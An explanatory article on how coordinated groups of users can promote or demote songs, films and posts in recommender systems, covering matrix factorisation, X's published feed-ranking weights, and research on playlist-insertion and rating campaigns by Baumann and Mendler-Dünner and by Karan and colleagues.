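# Algorithmic collective action by users of recommender systems: how fans and opponents promote or demote artists and content

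## How rankings learn from users, and what a group can change

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees, based on records of past behaviour. Music services, bookshops, video sites and social networks all use one. Because the software learns from what users do, a group that coordinates what it plays, rates, likes or blocks can change what everyone else sees. Computer scientists call this algorithmic collective action, in which a group of users with a shared goal, called a collective, tries to change a learning system's output by changing the data it supplies.

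Such groups mostly form around a target item, which may be a song, film, book, artist or single post. A promoter is a collective that wants its target ranked higher, and a demoter is one that wants its target ranked lower. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) imagine fans trying to promote a small artist's work, a second group trying to demote a controversial figure, and a third, angry about a platform's policy on AI art, trying to make the platform's recommendations worse for everyone. All three could act on the same platform at the same time without knowing about each other. Research on fake ratings dates from the early 2000s, but a mathematical theory of ordinary users acting together came only in 2023.

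### From plays and ratings to a list

A recommender learns from a large table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Each cell records what the user did with the item, such as a star rating, a like, a number of plays, a skip after ten seconds or a block. Nearly all the cells are empty, since nobody has heard more than a small fraction of a music catalogue, and the recommender has to estimate the missing values.

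Matrix factorisation is a standard way to predict how a user will rate an item. It gives each user and each item a short list of numbers, then multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the products to get the predicted rating. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions come close to users' actual ratings.

Suppose each list has two numbers. Ana's list is (2, 0.5) and Ben's is (0.5, 2). Neither has heard songs A (2, 0.5), B (0.5, 2) or C (1, 1). Ana's predicted scores are 2 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 4.25 for A, 2 for B and 2.5 for C. Ben's are 2 for A, 4.25 for B and 2.5 for C. If the app suggests one song to each of them, Ana gets A, Ben gets B, and neither gets C.

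Now some fans of C, whose other listening resembles Ana's, give it the highest possible rating. The next training run fits these ratings partly by raising C's numbers, mainly the first, to, say, (2.2, 1). Ana's score for C rises to 4.9, so C replaces A in her app although she has done nothing. Ben's score for C rises to 3.1, but B stays ahead. If the fans had moved C only to (1.8, 1), Ana's score for it would have been 4.1, and the campaign would have had no visible result because she would still be getting A.

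A collective therefore mainly influences users with similar tastes, and its influence comes in jumps because each user sees only the k highest-ranked items, called the top-k list. An item ranked k+1 is not shown, however close it came, so researchers often measure success by the hit ratio at k (HR@k), the fraction of users who have a given item in their top-k list. For song C, HR@1 went from zero to one half. Large platforms now mostly use neural networks instead of two-number lists, but these also learn from recorded behaviour and show only the top k items for some k.

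### Three places to push

Song C's fans changed the data that a model learns from. This method is slow because it has no effect until the platform retrains the model, and the collective cannot easily check the result because every user gets a different list.

A live counter is simpler. Charts and trending lists add up plays, sales or mentions over a day or a week, sort by the total, and show everybody the same list. Each extra play adds one to the total if the platform's rules accept it, whatever the group's tastes. The group doesn't have to wait for a model to be retrained.

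The last place a group can have an effect is the displayed average, such as a film's star rating, and the size of the effect depends on how many people have already rated the item. If a hundred people each give one star to a film with an average of 4.0, the average falls to 3.99 if the film already had 50,000 ratings, to 3.73 if it had 1,000, and to 1.5 if it had 20. Review bombing, in which many people give low ratings in a short time, often for reasons other than the item's quality, therefore does the most damage to new or obscure items.

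The usual measure of a collective's strength is its share, α, the fraction of users or training data that it controls. But the denominator differs across the three places. A hundred people are a tiny share of a streaming service's users but may be five sixths of the people who have rated one film. One act can also affect two places at once. For example, a one-star rating lowers the average on the page and may enter the training data.

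### A published formula: the For You feed on X

Few platforms disclose how much each signal counts, but X, called Twitter until 2023, now does. On 13 August 2026 the company added the weights it uses to the public code behind For You, the default feed in its app, and it has revised them several times since. In the notes to its May 2026 release, X (2026) describes a system that combines posts from accounts the user follows with posts from strangers and ranks them all with a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots.

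*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walk-through of the August code, sets out the order of events. X gathers a few thousand candidate posts for the viewer. For each of them the model makes about sixty predictions: how likely this viewer is to like the post, to reply, to copy its link, to mute its author, to report it, and so on. The system then multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

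score(v, p) = Σₐ wₐ · P(a | v, p)

Here v is the viewer, p is the post, and a ranges over the possible actions. The weight of action a is wₐ, and P(a | v, p) is the model's estimate of the probability that v will take that action after seeing p. The system then reduces the score of a post from an account the viewer does not follow to 75% of its value, and each further post by the same author keeps a smaller share of its score, down to 25%. The system keeps 50 posts and shows the viewer 35 of them.

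Most of the August weights in the table come from *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), written for a Russian security news site. The figure for replies between mutual followers comes from the blog walk-through. The later weights date from around the start of December 2026 and come from Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's thread on the newest release. A dash marks a weight that the thread does not list.

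| Predicted action of the viewer | August 2026 | About December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Repost | 1 | – |
| Follow the author | 4 | 4 |
| Reply | 5 | – |
| Reply, where viewer and author follow each other | 20 | 20 |
| Quote | 5 | – |
| Send by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
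| Report | −234 | −234 |

X's weights multiply the predicted probabilities of likes and reports, not the number a post has already received. Reports are on average more than a thousand times less probable than likes, so without a very large weight they would have almost no effect on a post's score. X's developers added this explanation to the code on 14 August, and Antipov summarises it. It corrects a mistake many people made that month, when they divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The trade publication Social Media Today encouraged the mistake by describing the weights as points per action.

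A demoter on X can still push a post down by slightly raising the model's estimate of how likely other people are to report it. Suppose, to use invented but plausible numbers, that the model gives a viewer a 5% chance of liking a post, a 0.5% chance of replying and a 0.005% chance of reporting it. With the August weights, the post scores 0.025 + 0.025 − 0.012, or about 0.038. If the estimated chance of a report rises to 0.05%, which is still one in two thousand, the last term becomes −0.117 and the total drops below zero. The system squeezes posts with negative totals into a narrow band below all the others, so the viewer is very unlikely to see this one.

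It is less clear how much a wave of reports changes that prediction. Social Media Today wrote that a penalty applies only to the viewer concerned. According to Antipov, however, X wrote in its code comments that a reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave similarly, which one would also expect of a model that learns from everyone's data. X counts a negative act for ranking only if the post reached the user in the home feed, so reports from a group that shares a link in a chat and opens the post directly should not have the same effect. Coordinated reports may still have consequences through moderation, which is separate from the ranking formula, as *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out.

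Promoters have a more direct route, because X's learned ranking also uses live counts of likes. For new posts by accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers, Mick reports, early likes decide which post X tries out on strangers at around the sixteenth slot of their feeds. The trial lasts for the first two hours or 200 views. The first and 32nd likes each open another way for strangers to find the post, so even a small fan club can trigger both. Bookmarks have a weight of zero. X has also begun to label posts that press people to reply, share or click. According to X, "predicted replies are not counted" when it ranks a post with the label for replies, though Mick could not confirm that this is in force because one switch is missing from the public code. An organiser who asks followers to answer a post may therefore lose the signal the campaign was meant to produce.

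All these numbers soon go out of date. Between August and December the weight of "not interested" grew by more than a quarter, but the weight of a like grew proportionally more, so the number of expected likes needed to offset one expected "not interested" fell from 86 to 79. The changes over a longer period are larger. After Twitter first released ranking code in 2023, CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* cited the finding that a like was worth half a retweet and a reply 27 retweets. By August 2026 a like was still worth half a retweet, but a reply was worth only five. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted at the time that platforms often adjust such weights and that Twitter had already updated its file once since the release.

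The August figures are fairly reliable as a record of the published code, since several readers arrived at the same ones independently. The December figures come from a single user, who reads each release with help from Anthropic's model Claude. Whether the live site runs on the published code is a separate question. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told the news site TechCrunch that outsiders can run some of the systems themselves, but commenters under Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* objected that nobody outside the company can check that the feed they receive comes from this code. Their objection is sound, and it applies even more to platforms that publish nothing.

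### How few people are enough

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023), Hardt, Mazumdar, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues modeled mathematically how a group's size affects what it can change. They studied classification, where a model assigns each input to one of several classes. In their experiments, the model predicted freelancers' skills from their résumés.

In the simplest strategy, members of the collective plant a signal. Each of them alters their own résumé by adding a mark that hardly anyone else uses, such as an odd character at regular intervals, and gives it the label the collective has chosen, y*. The company then trains its model on everyone's data, of which a share α comes from the collective. Success, S(α), is the probability that the trained model assigns y* to a randomly drawn résumé once somebody has put the mark on it. For a model that learns its training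 data perfectly, and so always picks the most frequent label, the guarantee is

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) · Δ · ξ

ξ (xi) is the fraction of ordinary data that already carries the signal. Δ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the data in that fraction favour some other label over y*.

Each marked input counts as a vote for its label. The collective's marked inputs make up a portion α of the data, and all of them vote for y*. Everyone else's make up a portion (1 − α)ξ, and their votes favor a rival label over y* by at most Δ. If the marked inputs are otherwise alike, the collective wins when α is larger than (1 − α)Δξ. The bound also covers marked inputs that differ, where the collective may win on some and lose on others. A model that fits its data imperfectly can fall short of the guarantee.

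In the worst case, where Δ is 1, a collective with 0.1% of the data succeeds at least 90% of the time if one ordinary résumé in 10,000 happens to carry the signal. If one in a hundred carries it, the same guarantee requires about 9% of the data, or roughly ninety times as many people. A small group therefore has a better chance where almost nobody else is supplying data.

The bound does not apply to recommenders as it stands. A recommender produces a ranked list instead of a label, and the target competes with everything else for the list's k places. The difference in who benefits matters more. In the résumé case, people put the mark on their own documents and benefit themselves, so a rare mark has no drawback for them. Fans of a song want it to reach strangers, whose listening histories they do not control. A combination of songs that almost nobody plays is easy to take over, but few strangers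 will ever play it, so the song reaches few of them. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner have since applied the framework to song recommendation and tested it on the streaming service Deezer's model.

Hardt and colleagues also assume that only one group is acting. When Karan and colleagues let two collectives plant signals in the same résumé classifier, a collective's success rate could fall from almost 100% on its own to nearly 25%.

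### What collectives want, and how they differ

Promoters and demoters can also be broad-based rather than targeted. A broad-based promoter wants the whole system to work better and might supply careful ratings, while a broad-based demoter wants it to work badly, perhaps as a protest. Karan and colleagues, who proposed the four types, concentrate on the two targeted ones because a group that only wants one artist to do better need not conflict with the platform's aim of predicting tastes well. They don't treat the types as strict categories, and actual groups mix them.

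Their framework names six ways in which campaigns differ. These include the number of collectives and their objectives, since the résumé result shows that a strategy that works alone may fail when other collectives are also acting. Campaigns also differ in how a collective forms and who belongs to it. A fan club and a group of workmates bring different listening histories, whereas Hardt and colleagues treat members as interchangeable, so that only their number counts. The available actions differ too. Some platforms let users change an old rating, others only let them add new data, and people can normally alter only their own records. Access to the model matters because a group that can read the code can design a precise intervention, while one without access has to rely on simple tactics such as giving the top rating. X's release therefore matters to organisers, and the Knight First Amendment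 Institute had already named gaming as a risk of such openness in 2023.

The other two respects are whom the group tries to affect and how it measures success. Fans of one artist might aim only at listeners who already like similar music, or at everybody. They might count new listeners, while the artist's opponents would count lost ones. Either group can adjust its tactics only if it can see some result. A public chart shows one every week, while a personalised feed shows outsiders almost nothing. In Karan and colleagues' experiment with film ratings, the collectives have no access to the model and can only add or change ratings.

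### Real users and fake ones

Researchers studied shilling attacks, which push an item up or down with fake accounts or paid ratings, long before anyone wrote about algorithmic collective action. Lam and Riedl's *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (2004) is an early, much-cited study. The arithmetic is the same for shilling and collective action. Song C's numbers would have moved just as far if one person with a script had supplied the ratings, and formulas about α don't depend on who supplies the data.

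Collective action differs from shilling mostly in the position of the people involved. A shiller invents users, and a platform that finds them can delete them without wronging anybody. Members of a collective are customers with their own histories who change only data they were entitled to supply, so a platform that discards their ratings discards the stated opinions of real users. Researchers who study attacks usually assume malice and look for the most damaging data an attacker could craft, while Karan and colleagues ask who is acting and how the make-up of the group affects what it can achieve.

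In practice the two overlap. One devoted fan may keep five accounts, or leave a song on repeat overnight with the sound off. Music platforms call such plays artificial streaming and remove them from their counts when they judge that the plays do not reflect genuine listening, even though a real person made them with a real subscription.

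## Fans placing one song in their playlists: a test on Deezer's model

Music services mostly recommend songs that are already popular. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, trained the playlist model of the streaming service Deezer on a million playlists and found that 10% of the artists received 80% of its recommendations. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all artists get the same and close to 1 when a single artist gets everything, was 0.87. Songs already in many playlists got about 1.8 times the exposure that their share of playlists would suggest, while many rare songs got none. This popularity bias tends to reinforce itself, since a song that the service never recommends has few chances to enter the playlists from which the service learns.

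Artists can campaign against this, and more than 28,000 of them signed "Justice at Spotify", a call for more transparency and fairer pay. They can also buy exposure. In an early version of their paper, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner compare Spotify's promotional services Marquee and Discovery Mode to payola, the old practice of paying radio stations to play a record. They propose an alternative that costs the artist nothing, in which each fan adds the same song to a playlist they already keep and the fans agree on a rule for where to put it.

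### How the model continues a playlist

The model performs automatic playlist continuation, which means proposing songs to follow those already in a playlist. The data come from a competition on this task, which Zamani, Schedl and colleagues (2018) describe in *An Analysis of Approaches Taken in the ACM RecSys Challenge 2018*. Spotify released one million of its users' playlists, and contestants had to recommend up to 500 tracks that suited a given playlist.

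Deezer's model learns in two steps. It first gives every song an embedding, a list of numbers like those of songs A, B and C earlier, which it works out from which songs occur in which playlists. The order of the songs plays no part in this. A transformer then learns to merge the embeddings of a playlist's songs, in order, into a single embedding for the whole playlist. The score of a song for a playlist is

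SIM(s, p) = ⟨hₛ, hₚ⟩

hₛ is the embedding of song s, and hₚ is the embedding of playlist p. The angle brackets stand for the same calculation that gave Ana's predicted ratings. The model ranks all songs not yet in the playlist by this score and recommends the top K.

To train the transformer, the method cuts each playlist at successive positions and uses the songs before each cut as context. Training raises the scores that songs after the cut get for this context and lowers the scores of randomly drawn songs. The model therefore learns which songs follow which, so where a fan inserts a song changes the contexts the model associates with it.

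### One edit per playlist

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner impose an authenticity constraint, under which a fan may insert, delete or replace at most one song in a playlist. (The minimum number of such edits needed to turn one sequence into another is their Levenshtein distance.) In the strategies they test, each fan inserts the agreed target song, written s*, once and changes nothing else. The playlist remains one that its owner wants to hear, so taking part is little trouble. The constraint also distinguishes the method from a shilling attack, in which attackers face hardly any such limit.

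They measure success, S(α), as the probability that the K songs recommended for a randomly drawn playlist include s*. The drawn playlist is an ordinary, unaltered one, so the measure captures what happens to listeners outside the group. Amplification relates success to effort:

Amp(α) = (S(α) − S(0)) / α

S(0) is how often the model recommends the song without a campaign, which is zero here because the song is new and no playlist contains it yet. If fans put the song in 0.1% of playlists and the model then recommends it for 0.5% of playlists, amplification is 5. An amplification of 1 means that the model recommends the song exactly as often as it appears in the training data.

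### Why the place decides

A cruder recommender than Deezer's might take a playlist that ends on song X and recommend the three songs that most often came directly after X in its data. In a made-up example, X occurs in 1,000 playlists. Song P directly follows it in 120 of them, Q in 80, R in 45, and no other song in more than 30. Fifty of the 1,000 playlists, each containing 50 songs, belong to fans of a new song.

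If all fifty fans insert the new song directly after X, it follows X fifty times. It replaces R as X's third most frequent follower, so the recommender proposes it to everyone whose playlist ends on X. If each fan instead inserts it at a random place, the song is still in fifty playlists but follows X only about once. The other 49 insertions follow various other songs, and if the third most frequent follower of each of those songs also has a count of a few dozen, the recommender proposes the new song to nobody.

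Baumann and Mendler-Dünner argue that, in general, a collective that owns a share α of all playlists also owns about a share α of the occurrences of any context. If it always inserts its song after that context, it can raise the song's probability there by up to α. Random placement in playlists of L songs would put only about 1/L as many insertions after that context.

The example also shows that concentrating on one context is not always enough. Five fans who all insert the song after X would still lose to R, so a small group has to find a context where the competition is weaker.

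### Before a hit, or after a rarity

In InClust, the strategy for larger groups, fans pool their playlists, for instance through an app, and find the most frequent song, a hit H. They insert s* directly before H wherever it occurs, so that a playlist A, B, H, C becomes A, B, s*, H, C. They then find the most frequent song in the remaining playlists and repeat the process until they have used every playlist.

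Fans put the song just before the hit H, not after it, because the model has already learned what kinds of playlist lead up to H, and the embeddings of those playlists lie close together. The inserted song follows the same openings, so training pulls it towards the whole cluster at once. The fans need to know only what is in their own playlists.

DirLoF, the strategy for small groups, targets contexts with hardly any data. In each playlist, the fans pick the song Z that is rarest on the whole platform and insert s* directly after it, so that A, B, Z, C becomes A, B, Z, s*, C. Close to half of the tracks in the million playlists occur only once. If Z occurs in a single playlist and a fan owns it, the fans control all the model's training data on what follows Z, however small their share of all playlists. Finding Z is difficult because many songs occur just once in the fans' own playlists,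 and only counts for the whole platform show which of them are rare everywhere.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner also combine the two strategies, using InClust for every song that appears at least ten times in the fans' playlists and DirLoF for the playlists that contain no such song. None of the strategies requires access to the model's numbers. They assume only that the model has learned the patterns in its training data reasonably well.

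### What the fans gained

The playlists date from 2010 to 2017, come from Spotify users in the United States and hold 66 songs on average. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner set 20,000 aside, half for testing and half for validation, and trained a public version of Deezer's model on the remaining 980,000. They treated each playlist as one user and drew between 10 and 20,000 fans at random. For each of the 10,000 test playlists, they showed the model between one and ten songs, hid the rest, and had it recommend as many songs as they had hidden. They counted s* as recommended if it appeared anywhere in this list of several dozen songs, which is a much weaker result than being the next song to play. They repeated every experiment five times with a new random split and new fans.

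The table gives the average amplification for three group sizes. The number of playlists is each group's share of the 980,000.

| Where the fans insert the song | α = 0.02% (196 playlists) | α = 0.1% (980) | α = 0.2% (1,960) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed index 0, 1, 3 or 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed index 7 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Random place among the first ten | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Random place anywhere | 0 | 3.36 | 4.32 |
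| After the rarest song (DirLoF) | 22.82 | 16.38 | 10.73 |

Placing the song at a fixed position or at the end of the playlist gains almost nothing. At index 0, the first position, this is because no song comes before it, so the model never has to predict it. Random placement has no effect with 196 fans and some effect with 980. With 980 fans, the standard deviation was 4.45, larger than the average, so the result depends heavily on luck.

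With DirLoF, 196 fans reached an amplification of 22.8. Since their share of the data was 0.02%, their song was recommended for 0.46% of the test playlists, or about 46 out of 10,000, compared with two if exposure had been proportional to that share. The fans had chosen context songs that were nearly absent from the data, so those 46 playlists can hardly have ended on them. The model must have extended the association to other contexts with similar embeddings, which makes the method more useful than the counting example suggests, but also harder to target.

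With ten times as many fans, the song got into about 215 test playlists, less than a fivefold increase. InClust becomes the better strategy at this scale. It begins to work when fans place the song in around 0.1% of playlists. At 2%, it reaches an amplification of about 10, which puts the song in roughly a fifth of all test playlists. An ordinary song that occurs in 2% of playlists has an amplification of 1.8 and appears in fewer than 4% of test playlists.

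A further experiment tested whether InClust works for the reason given. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner took the three most frequent songs in the playlists of a collective of 1.1% and inserted s* either directly before them or at random places in the same playlists. Because the playlists were the same, so was the embedding of s* from the first training step. But s* often rose into the top 50 for the contexts leading up to the three hits when it was placed before them, and generally did not when it was placed at random. The hits' scores did not change, and one target song could join all three clusters at once.

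### Sixty fans or two hundred and fifty

The paper's best-known figures, 25× and 40×, use different baselines. The 25× is an amplification, which compares how often the model recommends the target song with how often the song appears in the data. The 40× compares the target with an average song that appears in equally many playlists without a campaign. Dividing 25 by 40 gives that average song an amplification of only about 0.6, so the model recommends it less often than its frequency in the data would justify. The 40× is larger than the 25× because the model under-recommends rare songs that have no campaign.

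Baumann and Mendler-Dünner also give different numbers for how many fans it takes. In the results section, they attach both figures to a share of 0.025%, about 245 playlists. In the introduction, they attach them to "as few as 60 playlists", and in the abstract they write of less than 0.01% of the data. Sixty playlists are 0.006%, about a quarter of the share in the results section. The number 60 goes back to the first version of the paper, and in a workshop version from July 2024 they give it as 60 out of a million.

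It is safer to read the 25× and 40× amplifications as results for roughly 250 playlists, not 60. The tables give an amplification of 22.8 at 0.02%, which fits 25 at 0.025%, the share that 250 playlists make up. That comes to about 63 of the 10,000 test playlists. The tables have no result for 60 playlists. An amplification of 25 is possible there too, but it would amount to only about 15 test playlists, so chance could strongly affect the result.

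Baumann and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the stakes for an artist with a song whose 10,000 streams are worth $40 at $0.004 each, which they multiply by 25 to get $1,000. They call the example purely illustrative, but it is still generous, because amplification compares the model's lists with its training data and is not a multiplier on streams. A listed song may also not be played. UNSW BusinessThink's *How playlists shape music streaming revenue and demand* reports that a playlist's popularity, the song's position in it and its fit with the neighbouring songs decide whether a listing creates lasting demand or almost none. A song placed fortieth in an automatic continuation because it once followed an obscure track has few of these advantages.

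### What fans would have to know

The DirLoF numbers so far are for fans who know exactly how often each song occurs in the training data, which no fan club does. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner therefore repeated the test with less information. A collective of 1% that could also see 1% of the other users' playlists kept about 30% of the full amplification, and one that could see 10% kept more than half.

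Stream counts, which Spotify shows in its browser version, did better. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner wrote a program to collect them. Although the counts dated from 2024 and the playlists from 2010 to 2017, a collective of 1% kept over 85% of the full effect. One likely reason is that a stream count exists for nearly every song still on the service, whereas a sample of one playlist in ten misses most rare songs and is too small to distinguish a song that occurs once from one that occurs five times.

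Stream counts work less well for the small groups that need DirLoF most. At 0.1%, the counts preserved only about half of the effect, so an amplification of 16 becomes about 8, which is still more than twice the average for random placement. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner regard these results as a lower bound, because a real campaign would use counts from the same period as the training data. However, the method depends on a number that the service chooses to publish, and a service that wanted to stop it could round the counts or hide them for songs with few plays.

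The strategy also needs a model that has learned its data well. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner normally trained for 18 epochs, or passes through the data. At α = 0.1%, DirLoF's amplification was 0.02 when they stopped after one epoch, 8 after two and 19 after eight. It then rose to 26 after twelve and fell to 16 after eighteen, with a wide spread between runs, so stopping early clearly weakens the method only in the first few epochs. A platform could hardly use this as a defence, because a model stopped that early would also have learned little about other users' tastes. Changing the model's other settings made little difference. Across six configurations, DirLoF's amplification at the same α ranged from 16 to 28, and the standard configuration gave the second-lowest value, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of settings.

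### Who loses the places

A list has a fixed number of places, so every place s* gains is one that another song loses. In the workshop version, a collective of 1% got its song into 6% of the test lists. The song took about 600 of several hundred thousand places, and the loss was spread thinly across other songs. When a collective of the same size used the hybrid strategy, the 157 popular songs that fans had placed s* in front of averaged 361 recommendations each before the campaign and gained about three, well within the margin of error. The other 2.2 million songs showed no measurable change on average, and Baumann and Mendler-Dünner found no sign that the campaign hurt songs of any particular level of popularity.

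Baumann and Mendler-Dünner compared the model's recommendations with the songs they had hidden, using three standard measures, and found a loss of accuracy close to zero at every group size. The loss was far larger for an imaginary campaign that is equally successful but always displaces the first song the listener really wanted. Even for collectives of more than 3%, the actual loss matched that of a campaign that displaces a wanted song in fewer than 15% of cases. The fans' own recommendations didn't get worse either. R-precision, roughly the fraction of recommended songs that were in the hidden part of the playlist, stayed at 0.28 for members with or without InClust.

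The harm looks small because only about a quarter of the recommendations match the hidden songs, so the promoted song usually replaces one that the measure already counted as a miss. The listener might have liked the replaced song, but the measure doesn't capture that. The finding is sound, but only for one song and one campaign. If a thousand fan clubs each took 600 places in these lists, together they would need about as many places as the lists contain.

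Baumann and Mendler-Dünner infer from the small loss in accuracy that a platform has little incentive to defend itself. But platforms also have commercial interests, and a company that sells exposure through Marquee has reason to object when fans get it for free.

### From the test to a real service

The experiment was a simulation that trained Deezer's model once on altered Spotify playlists from 2010–2017, and no listener heard the target song. A live service retrains repeatedly on behaviour that its own recommendations have shaped. A small initial push could therefore grow if strangers add the song to their playlists, or fade if they skip it, and the skips could also count against the song. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner leave these longer-term effects to future work, along with an app to coordinate the fans. They also note that no song in the original playlists stands out in the way a promoted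 one would, which suggests that nobody was using such a method at the time.

The experiment simplifies two things that affect how many people a real campaign would need. It draws its fans at random from all users, while the fans of one artist tend to own similar playlists. Similar playlists would probably help InClust, which relies on shared songs, but would tie the target song to the contexts of one genre. The experiment also uses only one million playlists. If the share of playlists matters most, 0.025% would be 250,000 playlists on a service with a billion. For DirLoF, the share may matter less than whether rare songs still leave gaps to fill, but a test of this size cannot show whether that is so.

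Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn that the technique could be misused. They assume one playlist per user, but one person could keep 250 playlists, and someone who controls a large number could use the technique for private ends. Popular artists could use it too. Amplification is highest for tiny groups, but exposure still grows with size: about 200 playlists put a song in 46 of the 10,000 test lists, and about 20,000 playlists put one in some 2,000. A star with 20,000 fan playlists would therefore gain over forty times as much exposure for a new release as a beginner with 200, if both sets of fans used the technique well. Baumann's doctoral dissertation, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), presents the method as a way to make recommendations more equitable for emerging artists. It can do that as long as mostly emerging artists use it, but the technique doesn't ensure this.

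### Later work

A later paper, *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), analyses users who deliberately interact with content that a recommender suppresses. It finds that, under common assumptions, an effective campaign improves the platform's own results, whereas Baumann and Mendler-Dünner found only that the platform loses little. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) studies likes, reviews and ratings instead of playlists. A group can supply these without keeping a playlist or knowing how rare a song is.

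Other researchers have dropped the assumption of a single group. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) develops theory for several collectives that act on one system. Algorithmic collective action also had its own workshop at NeurIPS 2025. Only two of the more than forty papers the workshop lists have recommendation or ranking in their titles, so most of this theory has yet to be tested on recommenders. Karan and colleagues ran such a test, with two groups pursuing their own aims on the same system.

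## Promoters against demoters: film ratings changed by two groups at once

When the fans of one film and the opponents of another use the same site, the site trains a single model on both groups' ratings, and neither group can tell how much of the result it caused. Karan and colleagues simulated this with MovieLens 100k, a set of 100,000 ratings, from one to five stars, that 943 people gave to 1,682 films on a research website in 1997 and 1998. The recommender uses matrix factorisation, as in the example of Ana and Ben, and shows each user ten films. The members of a group can have similar or different tastes in this experiment, whereas Baumann and Mendler-Dünner drew their music fans at random.

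### Forming a group and choosing its films

Karan and colleagues first train the model on the unaltered ratings, which gives every user a list of numbers. They sort the users into ten clusters with similar lists and choose a starting cluster for each of the two groups. In the main version, these are the two clusters furthest apart. Each member of a group comes from the group's starting cluster with probability p, and otherwise from one of the other nine. In a group of 20 with p = 0.5, about ten members come from the starting cluster and about one from each of the others. At p = 1, all members have similar tastes, while at p = 0.1 every cluster is equally likely, so the group is a cross-section of the audience.

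The groups have 10, 20 or 50 members, which is 1.1%, 2.1% or 5.3% of all users. Each group targets the ten films that its own members collectively rate highest. Promoters give their targets five stars and demoters give theirs one star, replacing any ratings they had already given. A group of 50 supplies at most 500 ratings, or 0.5% of the data, but the average film has only 59 ratings, so 50 new ones would nearly double its total.

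The model then trains again on the changed data. Karan and colleagues ran each combination of settings 100 times. As a check, they also tried random starting clusters and a different measure of the distance between users.

### Measuring what one group does to another

The relative hit ratio compares how many users get a group's target films with and without the campaign:

relative hit ratio = HR@10 with the campaign / HR@10 without it

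Promoters want a value above 1 and demoters want one below 1. To find out what a second group, c₂, does to the first group, c₁, the constructiveness score subtracts one relative hit ratio from another:

CT(c₁, c₂) = HR(c₁ and c₂ act) / HR(nobody acts) − HR(only c₁ acts) / HR(nobody acts)

All the hit ratios in this formula are for c₁'s films. As an invented example, suppose 10% of users would get the promoters' films without any campaign, 15% when the promoters act alone, and 12% when demoters act too. Relative to no campaign, the ratio is 1.5 with the promoters alone and 1.2 with both groups. The score is therefore 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, which means the promoters have lost three fifths of their gain.

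A negative score is bad for promoters and good for demoters. For example, demoters who cut the ratio to 0.7 alone and to 0.6 with a second group's help have a score of −0.1. The size of a score also means little unless we know what the group achieved alone. A score of −0.3 cancels a gain from 1 to 1.3, but hardly matters to a group that had tripled its hit ratio.

### Size first, similarity second

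Karan and colleagues tested promoters and demoters separately before testing them against each other. Group size mattered most, and in all four versions of the test, groups of 50 changed their films' hit ratio the most, whether they were promoting or demoting. The plots' scale runs from about 0.6 to 1.2, where 1 means no change, so demoters cut the hit ratio by roughly 40% at most and promoters raised it by roughly 20% at most. The average changes are probably smaller, because the plots also include the spread between runs.

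These gains are modest for a group with 5% of all users. They are not comparable to the amplification of 22.8 in the Deezer test, because the relative hit ratio divides by the starting value rather than by the group's share of the data. A ratio of 1.2 could mean a rise from 10% to 12% of users or from 1% to 1.2%.

How similar the members were hardly mattered for promoters. For demoters, the effects were strongest at values of p between 0.1 and 0.75, and groups whose members all came from one cluster did worse. Karan and colleagues wrote in a June 2025 blog post that groups between fully uniform and fully mixed do a little better, but in the paper this advantage is clear only for demoters.

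Matrix factorisation plausibly explains this. Just as song C's fans won it a place with Ana but not with Ben, demoters who share one taste should lower a film mostly for people like themselves, while the experiment measures its losses across all users. A group with mixed tastes has less effect on any one kind of viewer but reaches more kinds.

But the experiment can't settle this, because a group's targets depend on who is in it. A uniform group picks the favourites of its own cluster, which may already appear on few other people's lists, while a mixed group is more likely to pick films that everybody likes. Changing p therefore changes the films as well as the members. Changing the group's size also changes the films, since the joint favourites of fifty people differ from those of ten. An experiment could separate the effects by fixing ten films in advance and having groups of different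 sizes and tastes push them.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, whose work Karan and colleagues take as a starting point, observed that small, homogeneous groups find it easier to act together in the first place. They lose this advantage in the simulation, where every member does exactly as told, but they still have fewer ratings.

### Why demoters seem to have the easier job

Demoting worked better than promoting, and Karan and colleagues suggest that this is because leaving a top ten is easier than entering it. A film in eighth place drops off the list once three others overtake it, while a film in 300th place has to overtake 290 others to get on. There are far more than ten films to rank, so a small group can be enough to push one out.

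This is true of a film that starts on the list, but not of lists in general. Whenever one film leaves a top ten, another enters, so there are always as many entries as exits. The result depends on where the target film starts. If the demoters had chosen an obscure film that was on nobody's list, they could not have lowered its hit ratio. Their success depended on choosing films that were already being recommended to many users, and a group's own favourites are likely to include some.

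The choice of targets also gives demoters more room to change the ratings, because members have already rated their favourites highly and promoters can add little. Suppose 12 members of a group of 20 have given a film an average of 4.5 stars, and the model predicts 4.2 for the other eight. If all 20 now give it five stars, they raise these values by a total of 12 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.8 = 12.4 stars. If all 20 give it one star, they lower them by 12 × 3.5 + 8 × 3.2 = 67.6 stars, more than five times as much. Since training responds to the gap between predicted and actual ratings, the same number of people can affect the model much more by demoting a film than by promoting it.

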